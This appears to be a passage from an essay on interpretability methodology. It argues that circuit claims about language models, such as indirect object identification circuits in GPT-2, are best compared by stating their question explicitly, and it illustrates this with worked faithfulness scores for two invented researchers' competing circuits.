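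They also point out that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network and reproduce their experiments perfectly. For example, we can test whether setting three heads to zero would have changed the answer to the Mary prompt by running the prompt again with those heads set to zero. Joshi and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about some circuit claims when they warn that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt are "largely unverifiable". Their warning is more convincing for claims about a concept such as honesty, because we may not know which internal values represent it.

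### A sound measurement with the wrong question

The question form is most useful when a paper measures something correctly but a reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is −2 on some prompt and patching a set of heads lowers it to −5, the heads have an effect of 3, but they can't explain why the model preferred "Mary", because it preferred "John". A full description of the experiment would include the −2 but might not point this out, whereas anyone who writes out the question "Why did the model prefer 'Mary' to 'John'?" has to check that it did.

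Stating the question also helps readers decide whether a result is about their own problem. Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 small so often fails on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts about keys might turn to Wang and colleagues' circuit. If the model writes "the" on those prompts, the circuit could be correct and still not help this reader, who would need an experiment with "the" as one of the alternatives.

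### Comparing two circuit claims

Two invented researchers, Ana and Ben, study the same language model. Each claims to have found "the circuit for indirect object identification". Ana's circuit has 12 attention heads and Ben's has 15, but only five heads are in both. Before deciding that one of them must be wrong, we can line up their questions:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The right name has the higher average logit on a shared set of prompts | The same |
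| Foil | The repeated name has the higher average logit | The same |
| Prompt contrast | The two names swap roles | Three unrelated names replace them |
| Relevance relation | Heads that help to preserve the logit difference when the rest take counterfactual values | The same |

If Ben had also swapped the names, Ana's and Ben's entries would match in all four rows and their claims would compete. We could then score both circuits on fresh prompts. If Ana's circuit had a faithfulness of 90% and Ben's 60%, hers would be the better answer.

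If both scored 90%, each could be a circuit for the task, but they couldn't both be the only one. We could remove the disputed heads from the full model, whose logit difference is 4. Suppose removing the seven heads found only by Ana leaves a difference of 3.8, and removing the ten found only by Ben leaves 3.7. If removing all seventeen leaves 0.3, the model probably has two routes, either of which is enough. If it leaves 3.6, the disputed heads hardly matter to the intact model, and we should test how well the five shared heads do by themselves.

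In fact, Ana and Ben used different counterfactual prompts, so we score each circuit under the other's conditions as well as its own. The full model's logit difference is −4 on Ana's counterfactual prompts and 0 on Ben's. If Ana's circuit has a logit difference of 3.2 under her conditions, its faithfulness is (3.2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 90%. If it has a difference of 1.4 under Ben's, its faithfulness there is 1.4/4, or 35%. With Ben's circuit included, the results could come out in several ways:

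| Case | Ana's circuit, Ana's conditions | Ben's circuit, Ana's conditions | Ana's circuit, Ben's conditions | Ben's circuit, Ben's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 35% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% | 35% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 88% | 87% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 50% | 85% | 60% |

In case 1, each circuit answers only the question used to find it. Ana and Ben don't disagree about the model, but they should use different names for what they found.

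In case 2, Ben's circuit answers both questions and Ana's answers only hers. This would be unsurprising because replacing all the names changes more of what the model computes than swapping their roles does. Ana could still prefer her circuit for her question because it is smaller.

In case 3, either circuit is an answer to both questions, much as the circuits in ESM-3 were when researchers tested each one with the others' counterfactuals. The choice of prompts may have led Ana and Ben to different heads, but it doesn't make their answers incompatible. They should run the removal test to find out whether the model has two routes.

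In case 4, Ana's circuit does better even under Ben's conditions. Ben can't defend his circuit by saying he asked a different question, because Ana's circuit is also the better answer to his question.

These percentages are comparable only between circuits tested under the same conditions. Ana's 90% is a share of an 8-logit change, while Ben's is a share of a 4-logit change. Circuit size also affects the score, since a circuit that contained the whole model would score 100% under any conditions. In case 2, Ben should check that his circuit still scores well under Ana's conditions when he cuts it to 12 heads.

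The toy model shows what to expect if the foil differs instead. Suppose one circuit contains B and C, the other contains A and B, and the counterfactual prompt makes all three components inactive. For "Mary" over "John", the circuit with B and C has a faithfulness of 100%, and the circuit with A and B has 75%. For "Mary" over "the", the circuit with B and C recovers only 3 of the 7 logits, or 43%, while the circuit with A and B recovers all of them. Each circuit is a full answer to one question and a partial answer to the other, because B matters to both.

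If the topics differ because the researchers used different datasets, we should first check that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on both. On prompts where it doesn't, a faithfulness score would answer neither researcher's question. When two parts of the question differ, it is best to change one at a time, which means testing four sets of conditions instead of two.

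If two answers use different relevance relations, cross-scoring them may be impossible. Any set of heads can be noised or denoised, but if Ben's answer were a list of training examples, we could not run it as a circuit. His claim and Ana's could both be true, and testing his would require retraining the model without those examples.

The sceptic could do all of this with estimands, which are the better tool for calculating the scores. But the sceptic would still have to decide which estimand each claim about "the circuit for indirect object identification" refers to, because the phrase doesn't specify one.
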